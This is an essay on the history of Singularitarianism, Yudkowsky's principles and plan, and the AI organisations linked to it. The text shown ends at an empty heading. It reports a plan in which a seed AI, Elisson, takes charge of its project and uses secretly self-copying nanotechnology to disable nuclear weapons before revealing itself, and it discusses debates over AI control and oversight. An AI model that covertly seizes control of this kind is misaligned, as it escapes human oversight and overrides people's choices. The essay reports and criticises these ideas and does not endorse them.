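# Singularitarianism: the transhumanist aim of steering a technological singularity to benefit everyone

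## What a singularity is and who the Singularitarians are

Singularitarianism is a current within transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and intelligence. Singularitarians hold that technology will probably create minds more intelligent than any human. They think this would be desirable if people guide it well, and that people should therefore work to bring it about for everyone's benefit. They call this event the technological singularity, a predicted point at which technology, usually greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world so fast that older ways of forecasting fail. The movement grew out of the transhumanist circles of the 1990s and became more clearly defined in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher then aged twenty, wrote down its principles.

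### What people mean by "singularity"

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which an equation stops giving usable values. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, explains how futurists borrowed it. A giant star collapses under its own gravity until not even light can escape. Outsiders can see nothing past a boundary called the event horizon, and at the singularity in the centre the known laws of physics break down, making prediction impossible. Applied to history, the metaphor suggests a process that keeps speeding up and a boundary past which nobody can see. Brand adds that it hides "how good something is supposed to be for you", a question on which Singularitarians take a position.

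Since then, "singularity" has referred to several independent claims. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and distinguished a modest core claim from a much stronger one in each.

Accelerating change is the oldest of these ideas. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend the mathematician and computer pioneer, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that the trend seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He describes the conversation in one sentence, without mentioning thinking machines or marking which words were von Neumann's. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term for a point near which a function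 approaches no single value, finite or infinite.

The core claim here is that people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they saw in the past, because each technology helps to make the next. The strong claim is that the resulting change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so a forecaster can predict when a given invention will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

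An intelligence explosion is different because it needs a particular cause. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to a timeline of early ideas in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). According to the same timeline, the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959. Good named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

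Irving John Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever, could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings tend to omit this condition. For example, the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* stops just before it.

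The process Good described is now usually called recursive self-improvement. People use AI to build better AI, then use that to build better AI again. The expected result is superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

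I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but this is the weak step in his argument. The new machine might be only slightly better, and the next improvement might be much harder to find. In his strong version of the claim, Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. For an explosion, each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is below one, the process dies away, however clever the first machine was.

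Good opens the abstract of his paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He guessed, reasonably for 1965, that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he did not guess what later machines would be like because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

That refusal is close to the event horizon idea, which belongs to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a list of his non-fiction, Vinge called a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has found no earlier use of the word in this sense. He developed the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, where he defined the event as "a point where our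 models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and thought that technical progress without it would give people only a glut of riches that they never properly absorbed.

He saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
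- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, whose steady progress was Vinge's main reason for confidence. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely an easier route than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Yudkowsky thought AI would be easier to develop and included his reasons in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The Singularitarian movement took up AI rather than intelligence amplification.

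Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why superhuman intelligence would put an end to forecasting. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that ran them faster still would be as far from us as we are from other animals. He also distinguished a mind that is only faster than ours ("weak superhumanity") from one that is better in kind ("strong superhumanity"). A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach one human insight. By the same reasoning, a person cannot work out what a strongly superhuman mind would think by imagining a very fast human. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had met this difficulty first, as "an opaque wall across the future"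 that kept moving closer to the present.

The claim holds up better in its modest form, which is that the details of the world after such minds exist would be far stranger than most science fiction. The strongest form is that nobody can predict anything about that world. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, because to know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who could not have named one of Deep Blue's moves could still have predicted that it would win. Vinge also made predictions himself. He suggested that superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves, and that human extinction was one possible outcome.

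Vinge allowed that a singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right, nobody could automate the design work that sustains hardware progress. That progress would then level off, leaving the world with very powerful computers but without runaway progress.

Yudkowsky separated the three ideas to show that their core claims support each other but their strong claims contradict each other. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, he can't know what that world will be like, because he can't predict what smarter minds will do. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is true, his curve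 is too slow, because the researchers no longer think at the speed of human neurons.

People still confuse the different meanings of "singularity". In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about accelerating change, and someone could accept it and still deny that an intelligence explosion had begun or that the future had become unforeseeable.

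### Transhumanism and Extropianism

Singularitarians took their aims from transhumanism. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces the wish to acquire new capacities back to the beginnings of the species, but transhumanism became a named position only in the twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. Transhumanists argue that ageing, disease and the present limits of the human mind are problems for technology to solve, and that people should be free to use the solutions on themselves. The technologies they discuss include life extension, genetic engineering, mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer) and AI. The World Transhumanist Association, an international organisation for transhumanists, was founded in 1998 and has been known as Humanity+ since 2008. A transhumanist can expect these technologies to arrive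 gradually, without a singularity.

Extropianism was the libertarian-leaning branch of transhumanism from which Singularitarianism grew. Its founder, the philosopher Max More, used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meaning the extent of a system's intelligence, order and vitality, and of its capacity and drive to improve. He first published the journal *Extropy* in 1988. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, More and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and its email list followed in 1991. The list let scattered enthusiasts argue about nanotechnology, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and AI. According to Yudkowsky, the Extropians' FAQ once described the singularity as an inflection point, when technology develops at its fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objected that nothing follows from such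 a definition. The institute closed in 2006, when its board declared the mission "essentially completed".

### Who counts as a Singularitarian

Mark Plus, an Extropian also known as Mark Potts, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted the word to mean something more demanding than belief. An Alignment Forum entry quotes his later recollection that he asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it.

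*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then redefined both parts of the word "Singularitarian". It changed the meaning of "-arian" from a believer to an active advocate, and of "Singularity" from the idea to the event. A Singularitarian became "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Singularitarians also had to want it for humanity as a whole, so someone who planned to become superintelligent alone and leave everyone else behind did not qualify.

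Kurzweil loosened the word again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He applies it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they act on it. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, others have used the word even more loosely, for anyone who predicts a singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians", according to the same entry. He later gave up on "singularity" as well. On his website he complains that it has picked up "unsavory connotations" and tells readers to forget the word and think about technology that breaks the upper limit on intelligence.

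Whether Vinge counts as a Singularitarian depends on the definition. He meets those of Plus and Kurzweil, since he expected a singularity within his readers' lifetimes and had thought about its consequences longer than almost anyone. He doesn't meet Yudkowsky's, which requires thinking a singularity desirable and working to bring it about, because he was forecasting one and looking for ways to survive it. He said the period afterwards could be "pretty bad" and that he would have been more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away. He thought it would come whether or not anyone campaigned for it, because each step in automation gave too great a competitive advantage for any government to forgo. He did list research projects that might lead to a singularity through intelligence amplification, and he believed that people could still influence the starting conditions. But he had hoped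 to find a clearly safer path among those projects and admitted that he had not.

Singularitarianism requires several beliefs beyond Vinge's, and the full case its supporters have made rests on five assumptions. The first is that technological trends are regular enough to give a rough date for greater-than-human intelligence. The second is that once AI does the work of improving AI, progress will keep accelerating instead of levelling off. The third is that a mind far more intelligent than ours will be benevolent, or that its makers can ensure it is. The fourth is that getting there sooner matters greatly, because people who could have been saved die during every year of delay. The fifth is that the gains will reach everyone, including people who had no part in building the machines and no say in whether to build them.

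## How belief in a singularity became a programme of action

The Extropians talked about the singularity far more than they worked on it. According to *LIST*, an email Yudkowsky (1999) sent to their mailing list, members kept complaining that nobody discussed what to do now, that the people talking had no resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor. In April 1999 he started a separate list for Singularitarians, who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He approved each new member himself, but because the movement had more brains than money, he expected to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

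He also barred members from discussing ethics in general or whether a future was desirable in principle. The new list was for people who had already made up their minds, so he referred anyone who wanted to argue about these questions back to the Extropians.

### The nine principles

Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* nine months later. In an early draft he tried to make every principle a strict requirement that even an AI would have to meet to count as a Singularitarian. He had to hedge most of them so heavily that they stopped being interesting, so he kept only four as parts of the definition. The other five describe what Singularitarians tend to believe.

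| Principle | Type | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Definitional | The singularity people expect shapes who they are, but should have little effect on what they do |
| Activism | Definitional | A Singularitarian works to bring the singularity about |
| Ultratechnology | Definitional | The singularity is a natural event that people cause with technology |
| Globalism | Definitional | It happens to humanity as a whole |
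| Apotheosis | Descriptive | It may bring endless life and growth for everyone |
| Solidarity | Descriptive | Humanity's best chance of survival is to get there fast |
| Intelligence | Descriptive | More intelligent minds can find moral arguments that people have missed |
| Independence | Descriptive | Each Singularitarian pursues it as a personal goal, without leaders |
| Nonsuppression | Descriptive | Singularitarians don't try to stop others developing technology |

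Yudkowsky treated activism as a matter of degree and scored it by percentage. A person who helps when a chance comes up scores 25%, someone who looks for chances scores 50%, and someone who makes full-scale plans and creates chances scores 80%. The scale measures will and dedication rather than results, because not everyone has the time or talent to plan. He admitted that, for the moment, a Singularitarian's activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

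Yudkowsky's principle of "ultratechnology" rules out magic as a route to the singularity. He wrote that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. He also ruled out new philosophies of life, since greater-than-human intelligence had to involve better hardware, such as a computer or an altered brain. Singularitarians could have religious motives that did not affect the engineering, but anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". He was partly protecting the movement's reputation, because he expected it to attract "a lot of loonies" if it went public. But his argument also needs the principle, because people who think fate will deliver the singularity can simply wait for it, while people who think it has to be built have a reason to act.

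Yudkowsky called the best outcome Apotheosis, which means becoming a god. Every human being would live as long as they liked and keep growing in intelligence and strength of personality. He noted that 150,000 people die every day and said he was working to end death, along with poverty, child abuse, tyranny and every other evil he could name, but he cautioned that "It's not a promise". He had once been sure that superintelligent machines would be kind, but now thought they might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for their atoms.

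This hope also benefited him immediately. He wrote that he lived free of the ordinary guilt of a comfortable Westerner and could look any starving beggar in the eye, because he was trying to help. Since that relief depends on trying, a Singularitarian could have it even if the singularity never came.

Independence means that Singularitarians need nobody's permission or encouragement. If all the others died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone. Yudkowsky gave the example of Alice, who has money, Bob, who has a plan, and Carol, who has the skill to carry it out. Alice gives Bob a million dollars and Bob hires Carol. In an ordinary charity, Bob would be grateful to Alice and Carol would take orders from Bob. Yudkowsky thought neither should happen, because each is using the others to reach their own goal. He admitted that it was not yet clear how well this would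 work, and that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than the other principles did. An obvious drawback is that nobody has the authority to tell a Singularitarian to stop.

### From a forecast to a duty

Yudkowsky did not set out his whole argument in one place. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. People can use technology to create a mind more intelligent than any human, and will do so eventually if civilisation survives. This is a factual claim.
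2. It will happen only because people build it, so their efforts can affect how soon it comes and whether a disaster comes first. This is also factual.
3. Such a mind could end death and suffering for everyone. This is factual too, though he claims only that it is possible.
4. That possibility is worth the risk that the singularity goes badly. This is a moral judgement.
5. People who want something this important should look for ways to bring it about. This is also moral.
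6. The best way to bring it about is to build a self-improving AI before anyone develops more destructive technologies. This is a strategic claim.

The conclusion is that people who accept all six should start building such an AI now, or help those who are.

Claims 4 and 5 turn the forecast into a duty. Vinge accepted something close to the first three claims but not the fourth. Claim 5 is also more demanding than it looks, because most people think many causes are important without devoting their lives to any of them. Yudkowsky's answer is that 150,000 deaths a day would outweigh almost anything else a person could work on. However, this gives someone a reason to act only if their own work makes a difference. Claim 2 is about what people can do together, and one volunteer might change nothing.

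Yudkowsky did not say that everyone had to accept this reasoning. He thought being a Singularitarian was a personal decision, and his definition allowed selfish reasons for it. But people who made that decision and then did nothing could no longer consistently call themselves Singularitarians.

### Does it matter how strong the singularity is?

The principle called Singularity is meant to keep disagreements about the forecast from hindering the work. Some Singularitarians expected very fast economic growth that would end poverty and hunger. Others expected machines to turn the planet into computers, with every human living as an upload in a private paradise. A third group thought there was no point in guessing. Yudkowsky argued that these differences "shouldn't make such a large difference to our actions" and that all three groups should divide their efforts in about the same way.

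This is plausible when people are only choosing between ways of reaching the singularity. If the same AI project would lead to either the modest version or the extravagant one, supporters of both should want it to go well. The claim is harder to defend when an action makes both the singularity and a disaster more likely.

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky explained how to choose between actions. For each action, you estimate the probability of each future, multiply it by how good that future would be, and add up the results. His made-up example compares two actions by their chances of leading to a singularity or to "nanowar", a war fought with weapons built by nanotechnology. The first action gives a 50% chance of a singularity and a 30% chance of nanowar. The second gives 45% and 20%.

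He didn't say how good or bad these futures were, so suppose that nanowar scores −1, a future with neither event scores 0, and the weak singularity, which ends poverty and hunger, scores 1. The first action is then worth 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and the second is worth 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so the second is better. If the singularity also ends death and scores 10, the first action is worth 5.0 − 0.3 = 4.7 and the second is worth 4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3, so the first is better. The first action becomes the better choice once a singularity is more than twice as good as nanowar is bad. Yudkowsky said that he never did the arithmetic and that it was enough to get the quantities right to within an order of magnitude, but in this example a difference of one order of magnitude reverses the choice.

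Yudkowsky could reply that it's wrong to score a future with neither event at 0. He believed that if intelligence survived in the solar system, someone would eventually build an AI. If a late singularity is as good as an early one, and a future with neither event has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to one later, the second action is better however good the singularity is. So he can defend his claim in this example, but only by favouring the action that is less likely to bring about a singularity soon. To make the first action attractive again, he would have to count what people lose while they wait.

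### The Plan to Singularity

Acting on claim 6 required a plan. In *SITE*, an email sent on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to start an AI industry through open-source AI development, in which anyone could read, use and improve the code. He thought no single group had the resources to write a mind, but thousands of volunteers and companies might do most of the work if the software was useful along the way.

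The end product would be a "seed AI", which starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. Yudkowsky began with this and worked backwards to find out what had to come first. The main steps in *The Plan to Singularity* were:

1. Write Flare, a programming language that makes it easy to attach notes to any part of a program in a form that software can use. A simple version would come first, because other programmers could build it without Yudkowsky and an early success would attract volunteers.
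2. Build Aicore One, an AI with some general reasoning skills. Programmers would add a module for each subject they wanted it to handle, such as chess or cash flow. Its main job would be to help people write and debug software, which would give companies a reason to pay for improvements.
3. Bring the two projects together. Later versions of Flare would have the AI built in, and copies of Aicore around the world would share what they learned through a "Planetary AI Pool".
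4. Develop a compiler that can turn any program into Flare and then into fast machine code. The AI would now be able to understand and improve its own code.
5. Build Aicore Three, whose modules learn to work together without human help. Yudkowsky wanted almost all the safety precautions in place by this point, in case the singularity started early.
6. Build Elisson, the seed AI, and give it the goal of improving its own thinking.
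7. Run Elisson on the best computer available, if necessary by quietly renting a supercomputer for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars.

Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly through the human level and take charge of the project. It would then develop advanced nanotechnology, probably within a couple of days, in a small laboratory in the institute's basement. The machines would secretly copy themselves until there were enough to disable the world's nuclear weapons and stop riots. Then the singularity could "reveal itself without danger", and people would stop dying.

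He proposed a non-profit Singularity Institute to run all this. He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start and that $300,000 would support two programmers for three years. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion, the institute should "definitely" reach the singularity. He hoped most of the money would come from rich people in Silicon Valley. Articles and websites would bring in recruits, perhaps one useful Singularitarian for every thousand readers. If a government made the work too difficult, the project should be ready to move to Australia or China.

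The plan is detailed, but much of it describes things that didn't exist. Yudkowsky had more than half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he described Aicore One as only an idea. He gave a rough schedule for these first two projects and thought it pointless to schedule anything after them, although he set a target date of 2010 for the whole plan. An ordinary software team could have judged only the early steps, because the later ones, on which the singularity depended, were mostly descriptions of what the software would need to do.

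Yudkowsky also had to say who would decide what goals the final AI should have. His first answer was "Well, me, of course". More generally, he thought it should be whoever knew most about the AI, because he saw this as an engineering question. He did not want the institute's board to decide, and he rejected a vote, even a planetwide one. If the board interfered, the engineers would have the right to leave with the code and start a new institute. This safeguard against the board would not protect the rest of humanity from the engineers. He even thought it might be best to reach the singularity without it ever becoming a public issue. That is compatible with Globalism, which requires Singularitarians to share humanity's fate but not to consult the public beforehand.

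The plan was out of date within months. After Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that a private team might be able to build the seed AI in three stages. The institute no longer intended to develop the AI as open-source software, and might not need an AI industry. The goal had not changed. When the institute became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the singularity.

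### Later versions of the programme

*Singularitarian FAQ*, edited by Gordon Worley, gave short answers for other transhumanists. It kept most of the programme but changed the reason for it. Worley said that people should care about the singularity because it is going to happen whether they care or not. This fits badly with Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian, since nobody can make an inevitable event more likely. Worley resolved this by emphasising safety, because people can still affect how an inevitable singularity turns out.

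Worley wanted the singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". These aims can conflict, but he thought that the same research served both. He said that the chances of a bad outcome were high at the time because nobody had experience writing a general AI, let alone a safe one. As researchers learned more, he thought, they would bring the singularity closer and make it less dangerous. He assumed, without giving evidence, that they would learn to make AI safe at least as fast as they learned to make it powerful.

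Worley was also less attached to the *Principles*, which he called "just his ideas about how Singularitarians should be". But he kept the demand for action. He hoped to reach the occasional reader who would help write the seed AI "rather than die a starving artist in some gutter", and wasn't trying to persuade everyone. He asked people frightened by the singularity not to block the work, and suggested they help develop safe versions of the technology instead.

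David Wood, a British futurist who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, later gave the word a much milder meaning. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, it refers to a set of views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI with as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. He holds that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would fundamentally change human life and would be very hard to control. He also holds that the possible outcomes include both terrible and wonderful ones.

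This list doesn't require anyone to build anything, so a person could agree with all of it and still campaign against AGI. That person would be a Singularitarian in Wood's sense while opposing the programme in Yudkowsky's sense. Wood keeps something close to the first three claims in the argument above and leaves the others open. He is also less confident than the early Singularitarians that things will go well. Worley thought that any serious project could easily prevent accidents with "dumb" AI, whereas Wood warns on Transpolitica that even a design that is good for people in theory might go wrong when someone builds it.

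Wood lists his recommendations for action in a separate set of 21 rules, Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*. The first is "Question desirability", which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky had told members of his mailing list not to do. Others are "Maintain human oversight" and "Halt development if principles not upheld". Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression ruled out forcing other people to halt.

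Wood has since moved further from the original programme. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a post on his blog, dw2 (2025), he warned that the few people who own the most powerful AI might not share its benefits. A few months earlier he had written on dw2 that governing AGI as it arrives was no longer his top priority. He now wanted a global pause on any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until the world could be highly confident that the result would be beneficial. He still hoped for abundance for everyone, but thought people could achieve it by wisely using AI only modestly more capable than the systems of 2025. He put the chance of a pause at about two in three, while one of his readers put it at one in a hundred.

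## The organisations built on the idea

Yudkowsky's plan needed money and recruits, and he had started looking for both before he wrote it. The Singularitarian mailing list opened on 11 April 1999 and cost almost nothing to run because it used a free email service. In its charter, Yudkowsky hoped that enthusiasts without money would learn some pragmatism from internet tycoons, and that the tycoons would become more dedicated in return. Members could propose companies, ask for web space or find out where to get a brain scan. Anyone who wanted to announce what "Singularitarians" thought was supposed to win at least 80% support in a vote first.

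One of his sample topics was Webmind, an AI system that the New York start-up Intelligenesis was developing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel ran the company, and Shane Legg, a young New Zealander, worked for him. The company went bankrupt in 2001. Goertzel later founded SingularityNET, and Legg co-founded DeepMind. The mailing list did not last either. Yudkowsky moved on to another list, SL4, and later to the community blog LessWrong.

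### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000, took on the whole Singularitarian programme, including building the AI. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins provided its first funding. Within eight months Yudkowsky had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be kind, and the institute turned to research on Friendly AI, his name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for people as it becomes more capable. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, was an early funder, according to the New Statesman (2025).

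The institute stayed small and never built a seed AI. In 2011 its offices were four flats in Berkeley. In 2020 it received $7.7 million over two years from the foundation Open Philanthropy, its largest grant up to then. Yudkowsky had once thought that the lowest sum that would "definitely" be enough to reach the singularity was about 13 times as much.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which took that name in January 2013, now opposes the project it was set up to carry out. In January 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication, and argue for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI. In May 2026 it proposed a plan for averting catastrophe that the newsletter *AI Radar #27* called "draconian". Thiel, an early backer of the institute, now wants nearly the opposite, and has said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist".

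Members of the old circle still debate each other. In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated Max More, the founder of Extropianism, at a Humanity+ event. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky argued that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence whose workings nobody understands. More replied that too much caution also does existential harm.

### The Summits and Singularity University

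In 2006 the institute began holding the Singularity Summits, public conferences on the future of AI and its risks. Stanford University helped to organise them at first, and Thiel helped to pay for them. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first one a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. Speakers and attendees did not have to accept Yudkowsky's programme, so the Summits could reach scientists and investors who would not have joined his mailing list.

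Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions, founded Singularity University as a separate project. It opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. It drew on accelerating change, Kurzweil's part of the singularity idea, and largely left out the intelligence explosion. It taught future leaders how to respond to fast-moving technologies and awarded no degrees. Google, one of its main backers, agreed in 2015 to pay $3 million over two years so that students could take the summer course for free, but later ended its support. By then the university had become a for-profit company. It is now part of Singularity Group, which sells courses to executives and companies.

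In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web address and the Summit to Singularity University, a business that taught people to prepare for rapid change. The Summits soon declined under their new owner. The institute, which had set out to cause a singularity, had to find another name.

### SingularityNET

Goertzel stayed closer to the original aim. He had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, but he argued in his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* that the institute's fears about AI were overdone. He still wanted to build a general AI, and he didn't want one company to own it. In 2017 he and several colleagues launched SingularityNET, an online market where AI programs can sell services to people and to each other. It keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Goertzel hoped that general intelligence might grow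 out of many programs working together, an idea close to Yudkowsky's "Planetary AI Pool".

SingularityNET raised $36 million in about a minute in December 2017 by selling its digital tokens. The sale is weaker evidence of belief in the singularity than donations would be, because many people were then buying new tokens in the hope that the price would rise. SingularityNET spent part of its income on research on general AI and on meetings about "beneficial AGI", including a 2024 summit in Panama on how such an AI could serve everyone and who should govern it. That year it merged its token with those of two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which Ocean Protocol left in October 2025. The leading AI models of 2026 came from large companies with their own data centres rather than from Goertzel's network.

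### How DeepMind met its first big investor

The organisations named after the singularity helped bring together some of the people who built powerful AI, though they did not build it themselves. The clearest case is DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 by Legg, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. According to a review on the blog Millicosm of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who invested.

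Hassabis's own account emphasises chess. According to Business Insider (2023), following a report in the *New York Times*, he said he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, who he knew loved the game. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about how the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths, which impressed Thiel enough to win DeepMind a hearing. The two accounts are compatible, because Hassabis reached Thiel through Yudkowsky and the Summit and then held his attention with chess.

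Neither explains why Thiel paid. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because general AI was such a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The price alone might have put him off, but someone whose main aim was to bring about a singularity should have been glad to see the work become mainstream. Thiel therefore seems to have been acting at least partly as an ordinary investor looking for a bet others had missed.

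The founders also had different motives. Long before he met Hassabis, Legg believed that superintelligence was coming, according to the Millicosm review, and a biographical page, *Shane Legg*, records that the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his 2008 doctoral thesis. He was less specific later, when he said in *Google DeepMind founder and leader in artificial intelligence returns to Hamilton*, an article about a visit to New Zealand, that the founders were "believers that great things were going to happen" in AI. Many researchers with no interest in a singularity could have said the same.

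Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that he knew by the age of 16 or 17 that he would work on AI. That was in the early 1990s, several years before Yudkowsky started his list. DeepMind's early slogan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". The two spoke for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and Mallaby's judgement depends partly on what Hassabis chose to tell him. But it fits the way Hassabis ran the company. He put a great deal of effort into protein folding and weather prediction. Someone who expected a singularity soon would probably have concentrated on AI that writes software. Suleyman was even further from the movement. While Legg talked about radical life extension,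 Suleyman was asking nurses what they needed and learning that they needed better pagers.

Hassabis shared one important assumption with the Singularitarians, that AI would be safest if a single group built it before anyone else. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to do so. Yudkowsky had a similar plan with fewer resources, a small team with a laboratory in the basement. But Hassabis also drew on the Manhattan Project and on *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a gifted child who saves the world, so it is unclear how much he owed to Yudkowsky.

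After 2012 DeepMind no longer depended on people with unusual beliefs. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, had shown how well neural networks could work, and large companies began competing for researchers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Facebook had offered more money, but Hassabis thought Mark Zuckerberg did not understand how much AI mattered, and Google could promise enough computing power.

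### OpenAI's origins

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that sale. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake in DeepMind, had tried to buy the company in early 2014. Hassabis then invited him to join a committee to oversee its safety, which met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. At the end of 2015, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI. According to the Mallaby passages in the LessWrong review, Hassabis felt that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to double-cross him.

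Mallaby thinks that Musk was bitter about losing DeepMind. Musk also had a reason more directly related to the singularity. He objected strongly when Larry Page, a Google co-founder, told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Both men took superhuman AI seriously. Altman gave a similar reason in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public during their later lawsuit. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI's founding promise to benefit humanity as a whole followed from the same concern.

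These reasons resemble the old Singularitarian argument that the machine is coming and that it matters who builds it. In February 2023 Altman also wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for this. Farrell (2025) puts this more strongly in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reporting that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Altman's post is the best direct evidence that Singularitarian ideas helped to create OpenAI, because he was one of its founders. However, he wrote it more than seven years after the founding and was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who by then thought that companies like OpenAI were likely to kill everyone.

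Other links between the groups, such as funding from Thiel, are weaker evidence of a shared aim. Thiel funded the institute and DeepMind and was among those who pledged money to OpenAI, but he chose companies for many reasons. He was also the first outside investor in Facebook, which isn't considered a product of the singularity movement.

The same caution applies to meetings. In 2015, between Google's purchase of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director, attended a gathering with Yudkowsky, Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares of MIRI. The podcast episode *EP 7: The Scouts* describes it as an attempt to bring hopeful AI researchers into conversation with worried ones. Their attendance shows that the people who started or ran these companies had heard the arguments, but their own explanations are better evidence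 of whether they acted on them. The 2010 Summit is an exception, because an introduction made there led to funding.

### Would these companies exist without the idea?

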